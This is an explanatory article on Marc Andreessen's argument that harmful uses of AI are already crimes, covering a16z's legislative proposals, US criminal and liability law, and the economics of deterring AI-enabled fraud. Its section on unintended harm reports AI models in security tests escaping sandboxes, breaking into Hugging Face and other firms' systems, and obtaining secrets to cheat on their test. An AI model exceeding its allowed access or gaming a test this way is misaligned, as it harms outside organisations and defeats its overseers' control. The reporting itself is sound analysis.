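# Andreessen's claim that AI misuse is already illegal

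## What did Andreessen argue about criminal uses of AI?

The American investor Marc Andreessen argues that governments should limit the damage from criminal uses of AI by aiming rules at the people who commit the crimes rather than the companies that build the AI systems. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) granted that AI will help bad people do bad things, but held that nearly all of those things are already crimes. He concluded that governments should enforce the law and use AI for defence, without restricting the technology itself. His firm has since turned the argument into a programme for state and federal legislation.

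At the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz launched Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies. Introducing him after the 2024 election, the Hoover Institution said the firm managed more than $40 billion. It invests in AI, business software, cryptocurrency, health and financial technology.

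Andreessen published the essay in June 2023, amid a series of proposals to restrain AI. In March, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others had asked laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, responded in *Time* that a pause was too little and that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate panel that the government should license the most capable models. Andreessen divided the people behind such proposals into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", company heads who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. He took the names from the two groups that favoured the American prohibition of alcohol. He argued that the Bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks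 that were "too big to fail" and after which those banks grew larger. Fortune (2023) reported that he expanded on the comparison a month later, on a podcast that his firm sponsors.

### Four risks dismissed and one accepted

Andreessen works through five fears about AI. He rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, that it will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, that it will cause mass unemployment, and that it will cause crippling inequality. Misuse is the fifth, "the one I actually agree with". (He then adds a danger outside the list, Chinese dominance in AI, and calls it the greatest of all.)

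In rejecting the first fear, Andreessen argues that AI will not decide to kill anyone because it has no goals; it is code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. His treatment of misuse depends on this argument, though he does not draw the connection himself. If he is right, there is a person behind every harmful act whom a court can try, and criminal law is at least the right kind of instrument. On the second fear, hate speech and misinformation, he accepts that every country bans some content. But he fears that once a framework for restriction exists, agencies and pressure groups will keep asking for more, and he says the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".

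The passage on misuse itself is short, and it runs in five steps.

1. AI makes crime easier. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will all benefit, "no question". Andreessen thinks this close to a tautology, since people have used every tool since fire and rocks for good and for bad.
2. Nobody can contain AI without tyranny. Plutonium is hard to come by, but AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses and copy from open source software. To stop it spreading, a world government would have to monitor every computer, and there would be no society left worth protecting.
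3. Existing law already covers the bad uses. Hacking into the Pentagon is a crime, and so is stealing money from a bank, creating a bioweapon or committing a terrorist act.
4. If somebody identifies a new bad use, the government can ban that use.
5. The authorities should turn AI to defence, in computer security, in biological defence and in the hunt for terrorists. Against fake videos Andreessen proposes cryptographic signatures, which let a viewer check that a recording is genuine.

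Step 2 is an argument against banning AI, the only alternative the passage discusses. Altman's proposal was milder. A licence or a compulsory safety test is a preventive rule, which applies before anyone has done harm, and a legislature can impose one on a few large companies without policing every computer on earth. Showing that a ban is hopeless does not settle whether such rules would achieve much once models circulate freely. The essay's case against milder rules therefore has to come from its earlier pages, on Bootleggers and on censorship. Those pages concern how regulators behave, would apply to almost any industry, and have little to do with crime.

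### What he wrote about law and prosecution

In the copy of the essay on a16z's website, Andreessen recommends "preventing those crimes when we can, and prosecuting them when we cannot". His argument is often summarized as "prosecute crimes, not technology", but that phrase does not appear in the essay, and it leaves out prevention, which he put first. He anticipates the objection that prevention would mean banning AI, and answers that prevention is the job of police, soldiers and security engineers who have AI of their own. He does not mean that the people who build the models have any duty to prevent crimes.

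Andreessen's claim about existing law changes as he makes it. He first writes that the law criminalises "most of the bad things that anyone is going to do with AI". A few lines later he is "not aware of a single actual bad use" among those proposed that is still legal, and he concludes, "We don't even need new laws". The first statement allows for gaps in the law, and the second covers only what Andreessen, though well informed, had heard of by June 2023. The conclusion follows only if there are no gaps. He then partly withdraws it in step 4, because a ban on a newly discovered use is itself a new law. The most charitable reading is that legislatures need nothing new today, and should pass narrow laws against particular acts when particular harms turn up.

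That reading fits what he told Stratechery a few weeks later. He said that people can use technology for all kinds of bad things, and that engineers build it, find out what those things are, and "deal with the issues as they emerge". He rejected the precautionary principle, which would hold back a technology until its safety is clear, arguing that if humanity had followed it, the world would be much worse, without the benefits of fire, the wheel or the microchip. His approach depends on society being able to absorb the first instance of a new harm, which is more plausible for bank fraud than for a bioweapon.

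The essay closes with a five-point plan that goes further than its passage on misuse. Large AI companies should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", but without a government-protected cartel, and startups should do the same without government help. Open source AI should face "no regulatory barriers" of any kind. Today the open source point mainly concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The fourth point, on misuse, is that governments should work with the private sector to use AI to strengthen society's defences. The fifth is about beating China. In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs asked who was supposed to do this defensive work, given Andreessen's hostility to government. The fourth point partly answers him, but the plan doesn't mention police, prosecutors or courts, although the misuse passage put the law first.

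### Regulating use and regulating development

The firm's policy staff later stated the position in more lawyerly terms. The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* introduces Matt Perault as a16z's head of AI policy. His *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) addressed state legislatures and a new Congress at the start of their sessions, and the firm has relied on the distinction in its title ever since. Rules on use govern what people do with AI systems and are enforced against the person who does harm, while rules on development govern how companies build, test or release AI models and are enforced against the developer.

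Two analogies support punishing the misuse of AI rather than regulating how it is built. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, but legislators do not write a separate code for making hammers. Likewise, no single law governs how manufacturers build computers, but a person who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. Perault also cites the history of the internet, where Congress did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but held users and businesses accountable for what they did with them. He writes, "There are no exceptions in the law for AI." The laws he has in mind are technology-neutral, meaning they forbid acts such as fraud whatever tool the offender uses.

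The hammer example favors the argument. Governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, so the history is more mixed than the analogy suggests. How well the analogy holds depends largely on whether an AI model is more like a hammer or one of these other products.

Perault also argues that rules on development would leave the market to large companies, because they can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and startups cannot. The firm calls such startups "Little Tech", a label from Andreessen and Horowitz's *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which named bad government policy as the chief threat to them. Perault adds that rules on development do not protect consumers directly, because they do not change whether a criminal is liable for fraud or for sharing intimate images without consent. This is true of liability, but supporters of such rules hope to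 make the crimes less likely, and Perault's argument does not address that aim.

He does concede that enforcement may need money, technical training for prosecutors, and better information sharing between agencies. In the 2023 essay, he had treated the will to focus on enforcement as all that was needed.

### From the essay to the roadmap

In March 2025 the firm sent the White House *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, in which Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) repeat the computer analogy under the heading "Regulate harms, not AI model development". They want governments to enforce consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and fraud laws. They also say twice that these laws may have gaps, which they want legislators to identify and fill.

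a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes a good deal further. It sets out nine points for Congress, and the first of them, on punishing harmful uses, begins where the essay did: a person who commits fraud with an AI system has still committed fraud. But the firm now also asks the Justice Department and other agencies to work out how existing law applies to AI, to look for gaps and to recommend repairs, and it accepts that Congress may have to legislate. Any new law should address marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to what existing tools already allow. Enforcers should get the budget, staff and expertise to bring cases.

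This is consistent with the essay, since Andreessen had said that governments could ban new bad uses. The second point, on children, is harder to reconcile with the essay's statement that "We don't even need new laws". The firm would bar children under 13 from AI services unless a parent consents. For users a provider knows to be between 13 and 17, the provider would have to offer parents controls over content, privacy and hours of use, and tell the child that the system is neither a human nor a licensed professional. Providers would also need a protocol for users who talk of suicide. All of these duties would apply before any child comes to harm, so they are preventive rules.

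The proposal on transparency reaches the developers themselves. The makers of base models, the general models on which other products run, would have to publish a short list of facts:

- who built the model
- when it came out, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its licence or terms of service

Less powerful models would be exempt. This is a real but small concession, because a reader could not learn from anything on the list what harm the model could do.

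Of a16z's proposals, the one on national security is the hardest to reconcile with Andreessen's 2023 essay. As one option, a16z suggests that a federal technical office should test AI models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". In the essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI might develop a mind of its own "a superstitious handwave" and dismissed the danger as a category error. Testing for that danger treats it as an empirical question, though a firm can want a test for something it never expects to find, and the stated aim is for policy to follow "evidence, not headlines".

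In January 2025 the firm used the distinction between use and development to tell governments what to regulate and what to leave alone. The roadmap also uses it to divide the work between them. Congress should "take the lead in regulating model development", and the states should police harmful use within their borders. The firm thus accepts regulation of development, provided that the federal government does it. But the roadmap does not require a licence or make a model's release depend on passing the federal tests. The firm has moved very little on the point that mattered most to Andreessen in 2023, that companies should be free to build and release models.

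### Andreessen in 2026

Andreessen's own emphasis has changed less than his firm's. In *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discussed in June what stands in the way of progress. According to the firm's summary, Andreessen laid most of the blame on institutions, through regulation, policy choices and limits on infrastructure. He now has a formal role in that policy. CSIS, which hosted the discussion, describes him on its *Beyond P(doom)* page as an adviser to the President through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

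He had come closer to the subject of misuse a month earlier, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). According to a machine-made transcript from StationLM, he and Rogan talked about Flock, a company whose AI searches city camera feeds for particular cars. Austin had switched Flock off after complaints about privacy. Andreessen said the police there then spent days failing to find a group of young people who had been shooting at houses and passers-by, and caught them only when they drove into a neighbouring town that was using the system.

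When Joe Rogan asked about abuse, Andreessen readily agreed that a corrupt police chief could track a personal enemy, or a mayor could go after political opponents. He said it was legitimate to ask what the controls and the penalties for abuse should be, but he questioned whether a city should really "give up the entire thing". This applies his 2023 reasoning, that we should keep the technology and punish the person who misuses it, to a tool of the state. But he also mentioned, for comparison, the warrant that police must get before they search a house. Rules on use can therefore prevent abuse as well as punish it, so a legislature that declines to regulate development can still do more than punish people afterward.

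Flock is one of a16z's companies, and the firm also has a financial interest in the wider argument, because it profits when AI startups grow and rules on development would cost those startups money. Masnick and Bode note on the blog Techdirt that Andreessen has also sat on Meta's board for years. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, reports that a16z is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. By the essay's own definition, people who stand to profit from the policy they recommend come close to being Bootleggers. Andreessen also wrote there that impugning motives is not enough, and that one has to consider both groups' arguments "on their merits".

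## Are harmful uses of AI already illegal?

American law already covers the four deliberate crimes that Andreessen gave as examples in the essay on a16z's website. To convict someone, prosecutors must normally prove both an act and a state of mind. The main federal offences, all in Title 18 of the US Code, are these:

| Example | Offence | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking into the Pentagon | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (section 1030) | Entering a non-public government computer without authorization | Intent to enter |
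| Stealing money from a bank | Wire fraud (section 1343), bank fraud (section 1344) | Carrying out a scheme to get money by deception, over interstate communications or from a bank | Intent to defraud |
| Creating a bioweapon | Biological weapons (section 175) | Developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent | Knowledge, and the purpose of using the agent as a weapon |
| Committing a terrorist act | Terrorism across national boundaries (section 2332b), material support (section 2339A) | Killing or maiming people, or supplying money, training or equipment for such a crime | The intent that the violent crime requires; for support, knowing or intending that it will serve the crime |

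None of these offences depends on which tool the offender uses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does mention computers, but as the target. Breaking into a Pentagon server is the same crime whether someone uses a stolen password or directs an AI agent to find a way in. In a fraud case, a cloned voice is a false pretence, just like a forged letter. Federal law has no general crime of domestic terrorism, but prosecutors can bring murder, bombing or weapons charges against an attacker who has no foreign links.

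The police can act before any harm occurs. Someone who intends to commit any of these crimes and takes a substantial step towards it is already guilty of an attempt. Conspiracy is also a crime, but it requires an agreement between at least two people, so it does not cover a lone offender whose only helpers are AI agents. Anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies can go to prison for up to ten years, even if prosecutors cannot prove a plan to use it. These rules apply to the person who plans the attack or holds the material. A company whose model can produce instructions for growing a pathogen commits none of these crimes unless somebody there knows of an attack or intends one.

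Regulators have said much the same as Andreessen. In April 2023, two months before the essay, four federal agencies issued a joint statement on automated systems, and Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created no new crime. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order directs the Attorney General to give priority to computer crime, identity theft and wire fraud committed with AI.

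Courts convict people under these older laws. The Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes how David Anthony Sanchez posed online as the streamer N3ON and sent the organisers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-made recording of the streamer's voice. The organisers believed N3ON had agreed to promote the project and transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, neither of which is specific to AI.

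The Pentagon example supports Andreessen less than it seems to, because hacking became a federal crime only when Congress passed a new law about it. According to The IT Law Wiki, the wire and mail fraud statutes covered some computer crimes in the early 1980s, but prosecutors needed more. A Department of Justice manual explains that in 1984 Congress chose to write a single new statute rather than add computers to existing offences. That history fits Andreessen's fallback, that governments can ban a new bad use, better than it fits his statement that "We don't even need new laws".

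### Sexual deepfakes

Andreessen wrote that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was still legal. Sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or videos of real people naked or having sex, were a counterexample at the time. People had been posting them online since late 2017. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover them in July 2019, and other states followed, but in June 2023 no federal statute made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult. In states without such a law, publishing one was a crime only if it fitted another offence, such as harassment or extortion.

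The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without their consent. The Act covers AI-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries". Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio, a state that still has no deepfake law. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that Strahler sent one woman AI-made images of her having sex with male relatives, and posted images of local boys to a site devoted to child sexual abuse. Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 but released him, and he kept harassing his victims until the FBI took over the case in June. According to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating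 AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026), he pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026.

Only the third of those offences was new. Its maximum penalty is two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child, so the older crimes probably account for most of the sentence. Andreessen could fairly cite the case, because existing law covered much of the conduct and Congress filled the gap with a narrow ban on an act, as he had recommended. But his factual claim was wrong when he made it, and the remedy was slow. About seven and a half years passed between the first sexual deepfakes and the federal crime, and almost sixteen more months passed before the first sentence. A rule on developers might have been no quicker, since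 a legislature would have had to pass that too.

The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. Its AI Act of 2024 originally contained no such ban, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 added one. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect on 2 December. It also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. The ban reaches further than the American Take It Down Act, under which a person commits a crime only by publishing an image or threatening to. Someone who makes a deepfake of a colleague and keeps it has not broken the American law, but the EU can act against the company that supplied the app.

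American prosecutors can also pursue the supplier of a tool made for crime. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a Manhattan judge sentenced a Ukrainian developer to the year he had already served for running an AI-driven site that produced fake identity documents. A case against the supplier of a general-purpose model would be much harder, because most of the model's users have lawful aims.

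A court can also refuse to enforce a legislature's ban on a use of AI. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a possession charge against a software engineer (*United States v. Anderegg*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of children who do not exist. A federal statute already prohibited possessing such obscene images, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home. It made an exception for images of real children in 1990, but in 2002 it rejected the government's reasons for extending the ban to virtual ones. The Seventh Circuit judges had "some concerns" about these distinctions but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) calls on the Court to clarify the law.

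The limit is narrow, since Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. But "we ban that use" is not always within the power of American legislatures.

### Harm that nobody intended

Andreessen wrote about bad people doing bad things, which leaves out accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It ran them in a sandbox meant to be closed off from the internet, with a piece of third-party software as the only outside link. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and took about 17,000 actions there with little or no human direction.

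*OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and obtained secret information they could use to cheat on the test. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also got into accounts on four other services, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (The Straits Times, 2026). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

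The disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own security tests. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. The company blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access to it. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta said one of its models had also hacked another company during a security test. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, which it attributed to Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests for it.

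The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly broke into Hugging Face in the same way would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But prosecutors cannot charge a model, and the people who ran the test did not mean to enter Hugging Face's computers. American courts generally judge a company's criminal intent by that of its employees, so if no employee had it, the company probably did not either. The Anthropic and Meta breaches raise the same problem, because nobody decides to break in by misconfiguring a test by mistake.

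Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors might get round this by using a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They suggest that a company might be reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off its safeguards and left it a way to reach the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The clause still requires intentional access, which these cases lack.

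They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay in the sandbox. No court has yet ruled on how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. In Britain, where the main computer crime statute dates from 1990, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be an offence. Filling that gap would take a new law that punished people who build or release AI systems.

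These incidents are consistent with what Andreessen wrote about criminals, but they weaken the larger case against regulating development, which depends on crime being the main way that AI does harm. People set up the tests that led to the intrusions, but none of those people had the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires.

### Suing the developer

Civil liability often does not require a guilty mind. To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and that this failure caused the loss. The Independent Tribune notes that if such breaches become common, companies will find it harder to call them unforeseeable. A California law, Assembly Bill 316, also prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. The company can still argue that its conduct did not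 cause the injury, or that others share the responsibility.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective design or a missing warning, sometimes without proof of carelessness. It would suit a case in which a company sold an agent that then malfunctioned while a customer was using it. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because one of the models was still in internal testing. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product, and they often refuse compensation for purely financial loss. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that no single rule is enough, and that different kinds of AI harm call for negligence, product liability, strict liability (which requires no fault) or new legislation. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) also considers no-fault compensation funds, which would pay victims quickly without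 deciding who was to blame.

All of this except the compensation funds requires somebody to bring a case. Delangue has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI, and two of the three organisations that Claude entered did not know about it until Anthropic looked.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, replies in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that existing liability rules are flexible, have adapted to new technologies before and are already adapting to AI. It argues that using AI does not excuse a person's negligence in court. On this view, a duty to assess risks in advance is a "bank shot", while punishing the harmful act "aims straight at the target". The guide proposes that courts presume the user responsible for what a model produces at the user's request, unless the developer is clearly at fault, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing. It also proposes legal protection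 for developers who promptly report their models' failures to a federal agency.

The reply is reasonable on negligence, and in the July tests the developers were also the users. But the guide also suggests changing existing law. It suggests that legislators consider caps on damages and a time limit on claims after a product's release, and it recommends that each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Those changes would protect startups from ruinous judgments but also weaken the incentive to be careful that liability is supposed to provide.

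Ramakrishnan (2026) objects that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own for the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Anthropic's review illustrates the difficulty, because a company has a reason not to search its records if it would mainly find grounds for lawsuits against itself. Anthropic's proposal to protect companies that report failures would reduce that problem, but it would not require companies to search.

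Existing law can also threaten the freedom to build that Andreessen wanted to protect. According to a16z's guide, plaintiffs are already suing companies over general-purpose AI tools that other people misused. They mainly argue that the companies failed to allow for misuse when they built the tools. The firm warns that if such plaintiffs win consistently, the liability could suppress AI development and leave it to the largest companies. Courts would then influence how companies build AI by applying technology-neutral rules much older than Andreessen's essay.

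## Can enforcement keep up when AI makes crime cheaper?

Enforcement probably can't keep up through convictions alone. Police already arrest so few online fraudsters and hackers that the threat of prison deters them only weakly, and AI makes their crimes cheaper to commit. Andreessen's case therefore has to depend on prevention and defence, where the evidence supports him more but is still mixed.

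### Deterrence as a price

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from a 1968 paper by Gary Becker, which a later collection reprinted. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than he could get by spending his time and money on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offence, p the chance of conviction, and f the punishment, converted into money. The offender's expected utility is then

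p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value he puts on a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − pf. The expected penalty, pf, works like a fee for committing the crime.

Becker defined p as the number of convictions divided by the number of offences. If offences multiply and the courts convict no more people, the expected punishment for each offence falls, even if the law stays the same. As an invented example, suppose that courts can convict 100 offenders a year and that the punishment is as bad for an offender as losing $500,000.

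| | Offences | Convictions | Chance of conviction | Punishment | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| After AI, same capacity | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 |
| After AI, ten times the convictions | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| After AI, ten times the punishment | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | $5,000,000 | $5,000 |

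A fraud that brings in $3,000 was not worth attempting at the old fee, but it is at the new one. More people will then try it, which further lowers the chance of conviction.

Harsher punishments could offset a lower chance of conviction without extra police, but only up to a point. Few offenders could pay a $5 million fine, and a prison sentence can't last longer than the offender's life. Becker also noted a common view among judges, which early studies of American felonies supported, that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. If so, making the punishment ten times harsher would not make up for a tenfold drop in the chance of conviction. Judges and juries may also be reluctant to convict people when the punishment seems too harsh.

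Another remedy leaves the fee at $500 and reduces the criminal's gain. If banks and software makers block nine attempts in ten, each attempt at the $3,000 fraud brings in $300 on average, which is less than the fee, so the fraud is no longer profitable. This is roughly what Andreessen has in mind when he calls for using AI in defence.

The example also assumes that a different person commits each offence. If the same 10,000 offenders use AI to commit ten offences each, the courts still convict 1% of them, and a judge can punish all ten offences together. American sentencing guidelines for fraud recommend longer terms as the total loss grows. AI therefore weakens deterrence more if it brings in new offenders than if it leads existing ones to commit more offences.

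### Losses and arrests

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and reported losses rose 26% from the year before to $20.877 billion. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of those complaints, about 2%, involved AI. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total, mostly from fake investments.

The true share could be much higher, since the FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise AI may have played a part. But the category covers any complaint with "AI-related information", including frauds that might have succeeded without AI. It is also unclear whether the share is rising, because the FBI did not record the category in the two previous years. Total losses had already risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is not the main reason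 online fraud grew.

Arrests are harder to count, because no American database matches them to complaints. The rough estimate that people still quote comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way. The paper counted at most 927 arrests for computer crime by the FBI, the Secret Service and state and local police in 2016. The FBI's centre received 298,728 complaints that year, which gives an arrest rate of 0.31%. If only one victim in six goes to the authorities, the rate falls to about 0.05%. Police that year cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent ones.

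At those rates, the hypothetical $500,000 punishment would amount to an expected penalty of $1,550 or $250. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and Eoyang and colleagues found that the FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had developed from the centre's complaints.

Third Way's estimate has weaknesses, which do not all bias it in the same direction. It mainly counts arrests for hacking, but the complaints it counts include many ordinary frauds, and police may have recorded arrests for those in other categories. One arrest can also account for hundreds of complaints. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people at a call centre in Noida who had allegedly cheated more than 600 Americans. Even if the real arrest rate were ten times Third Way's figure, it would be far below the rate for burglary or assault. These figures also describe a time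 before criminals had useful AI.

### What AI has added for offenders

The best-documented cases come from AI developers, who can see what their users ask for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a single criminal who used Claude Code, a programming agent, to steal data in about a month from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent searched for weak points, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files and worked out how much each victim could afford to pay. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

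Extortion on this scale would normally have taken a team. The offender was probably not a beginner, since he gave the agent a file of his preferred methods, but he did not need to find, pay or trust accomplices. Anthropic banned his accounts, built new detection tools and passed technical details to its partners. It did not mention an arrest in its account of the response.

The same publication describes North Koreans who get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities and send their wages home to fund weapons programmes. Such workers used to need long technical training, but Anthropic found that some now seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without Claude. This is closer to the worrying case in Becker's model, in which people who could not have committed the crime before now can. The FBI has identified dozens of companies that hired such workers. American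 courts have imprisoned some of their helpers in the United States, but most of the workers themselves are beyond the courts' reach.

Romance fraud is a clear example of an old crime that takes less labor with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia and used an automated chatbot for some of the flirting. Such scams don't require AI, but the hours of conversation they take used to limit how many victims one swindler could handle. OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to another Cambodian scam operation, which may have been in contact with hundreds of people. Some apparently lost thousands of dollars each, though the company could not confirm this. It shared what it knew with the authorities.

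Developers choose which cases to publish, and they tend to choose novel ones. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that most of the offenders the company banned were adding AI to their existing methods to save time and avoid mistakes. This suggests that, at least up to October 2025, AI was making existing criminals more active more than it was creating new ones.

Developers respond faster than courts do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, nearly as many as the cybercrime arrests Third Way found in the whole United States for 2016. But a banned user loses only an account. He can open another, go to a competitor, or switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can ban him from using. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that anyone who downloads such a model can train away any refusal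 to hack that its maker built in.

### Offenders abroad

To punish someone in another country, American prosecutors must identify him and then persuade the government there to arrest him and either extradite or try him. Identifying him often fails because the victim has kept no useful records. Dana Simberkoff, a security executive quoted by TechTarget, says many organisations are not prepared to preserve the evidence a prosecution needs.

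The next step depends on politics. Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, and North Korea does not cooperate at all. Elsewhere, the police may be willing but short of skilled staff, or some officers may be involved in the crime themselves. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) describes a professional trade with managers, specialists, street criminals and protectors. An indictment can still stop a suspect from travelling, but that may make little difference to someone who never planned to visit the United States.

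International cooperation sometimes works. The FBI says that 13 joint operations against fraudulent call centres and similar schemes led to about 175 arrests in India in 2025. That year the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about the two kinds of fraud that such centres specialise in. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* (Peters and Jordan, 2019) describes a gang that attacked over 100 financial institutions in more than 40 countries, starting in 2013. Police arrested its suspected leader in 2018, after losses had passed a billion euros.

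Scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia are hard to deter for a different reason. According to the FBI, criminal organisations there force victims of human trafficking to run the scams. The threat of an American prison sentence does little to deter someone whose captors will beat him if he stops, and prosecutors find the captors hardest to reach. AI chatbots could in principle replace this forced labour, which would help the captives but harm the people the chatbots then contact.

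Hostile governments, which Andreessen lists among those who will misuse AI, are even harder to bring to court. Their hackers break American law, but the state that would have to arrest them employs them. The useful tools against them are sanctions, diplomacy, counter-intelligence and better security. Andreessen allows for this by relying on soldiers and engineers, but the fact that a state's attack is illegal gives little protection against it.

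American officials have adapted by targeting whatever offenders use within U.S. jurisdiction. A federal strike force against the scam compounds, formed in 2025, tries to cut off their American internet providers and social media accounts. This is still enforcement and doesn't require licensing AI models, but it puts pressure on intermediary companies that haven't cheated anyone themselves.

### More money, better detection

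Besides bigger enforcement budgets, a16z suggests partnerships with private companies to give prosecutors and judges technical help in cases involving AI. Third Way, which does not dispute Andreessen's faith in the law, wants something similar. It thinks the United States has put too much effort into building defences and too little into catching attackers.

If offences grow tenfold, keeping the chance of conviction steady takes ten times as many convictions, and in Becker's model the cost of enforcement rises with the number of convictions. A larger budget helps, but it would have to keep growing as fast as crime does. Training makes each prosecutor more productive, but it doesn't get suspects extradited from Russia.

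AI-assisted detection is a better answer, and it fits Becker's point that better technology, such as fingerprinting or wiretapping, makes any given level of enforcement cheaper. AI can group thousands of complaints that describe the same gang, follow stolen money through hundreds of accounts, and translate seized messages. But arrests, extradition hearings and trials still need people, so these steps would become the bottleneck.

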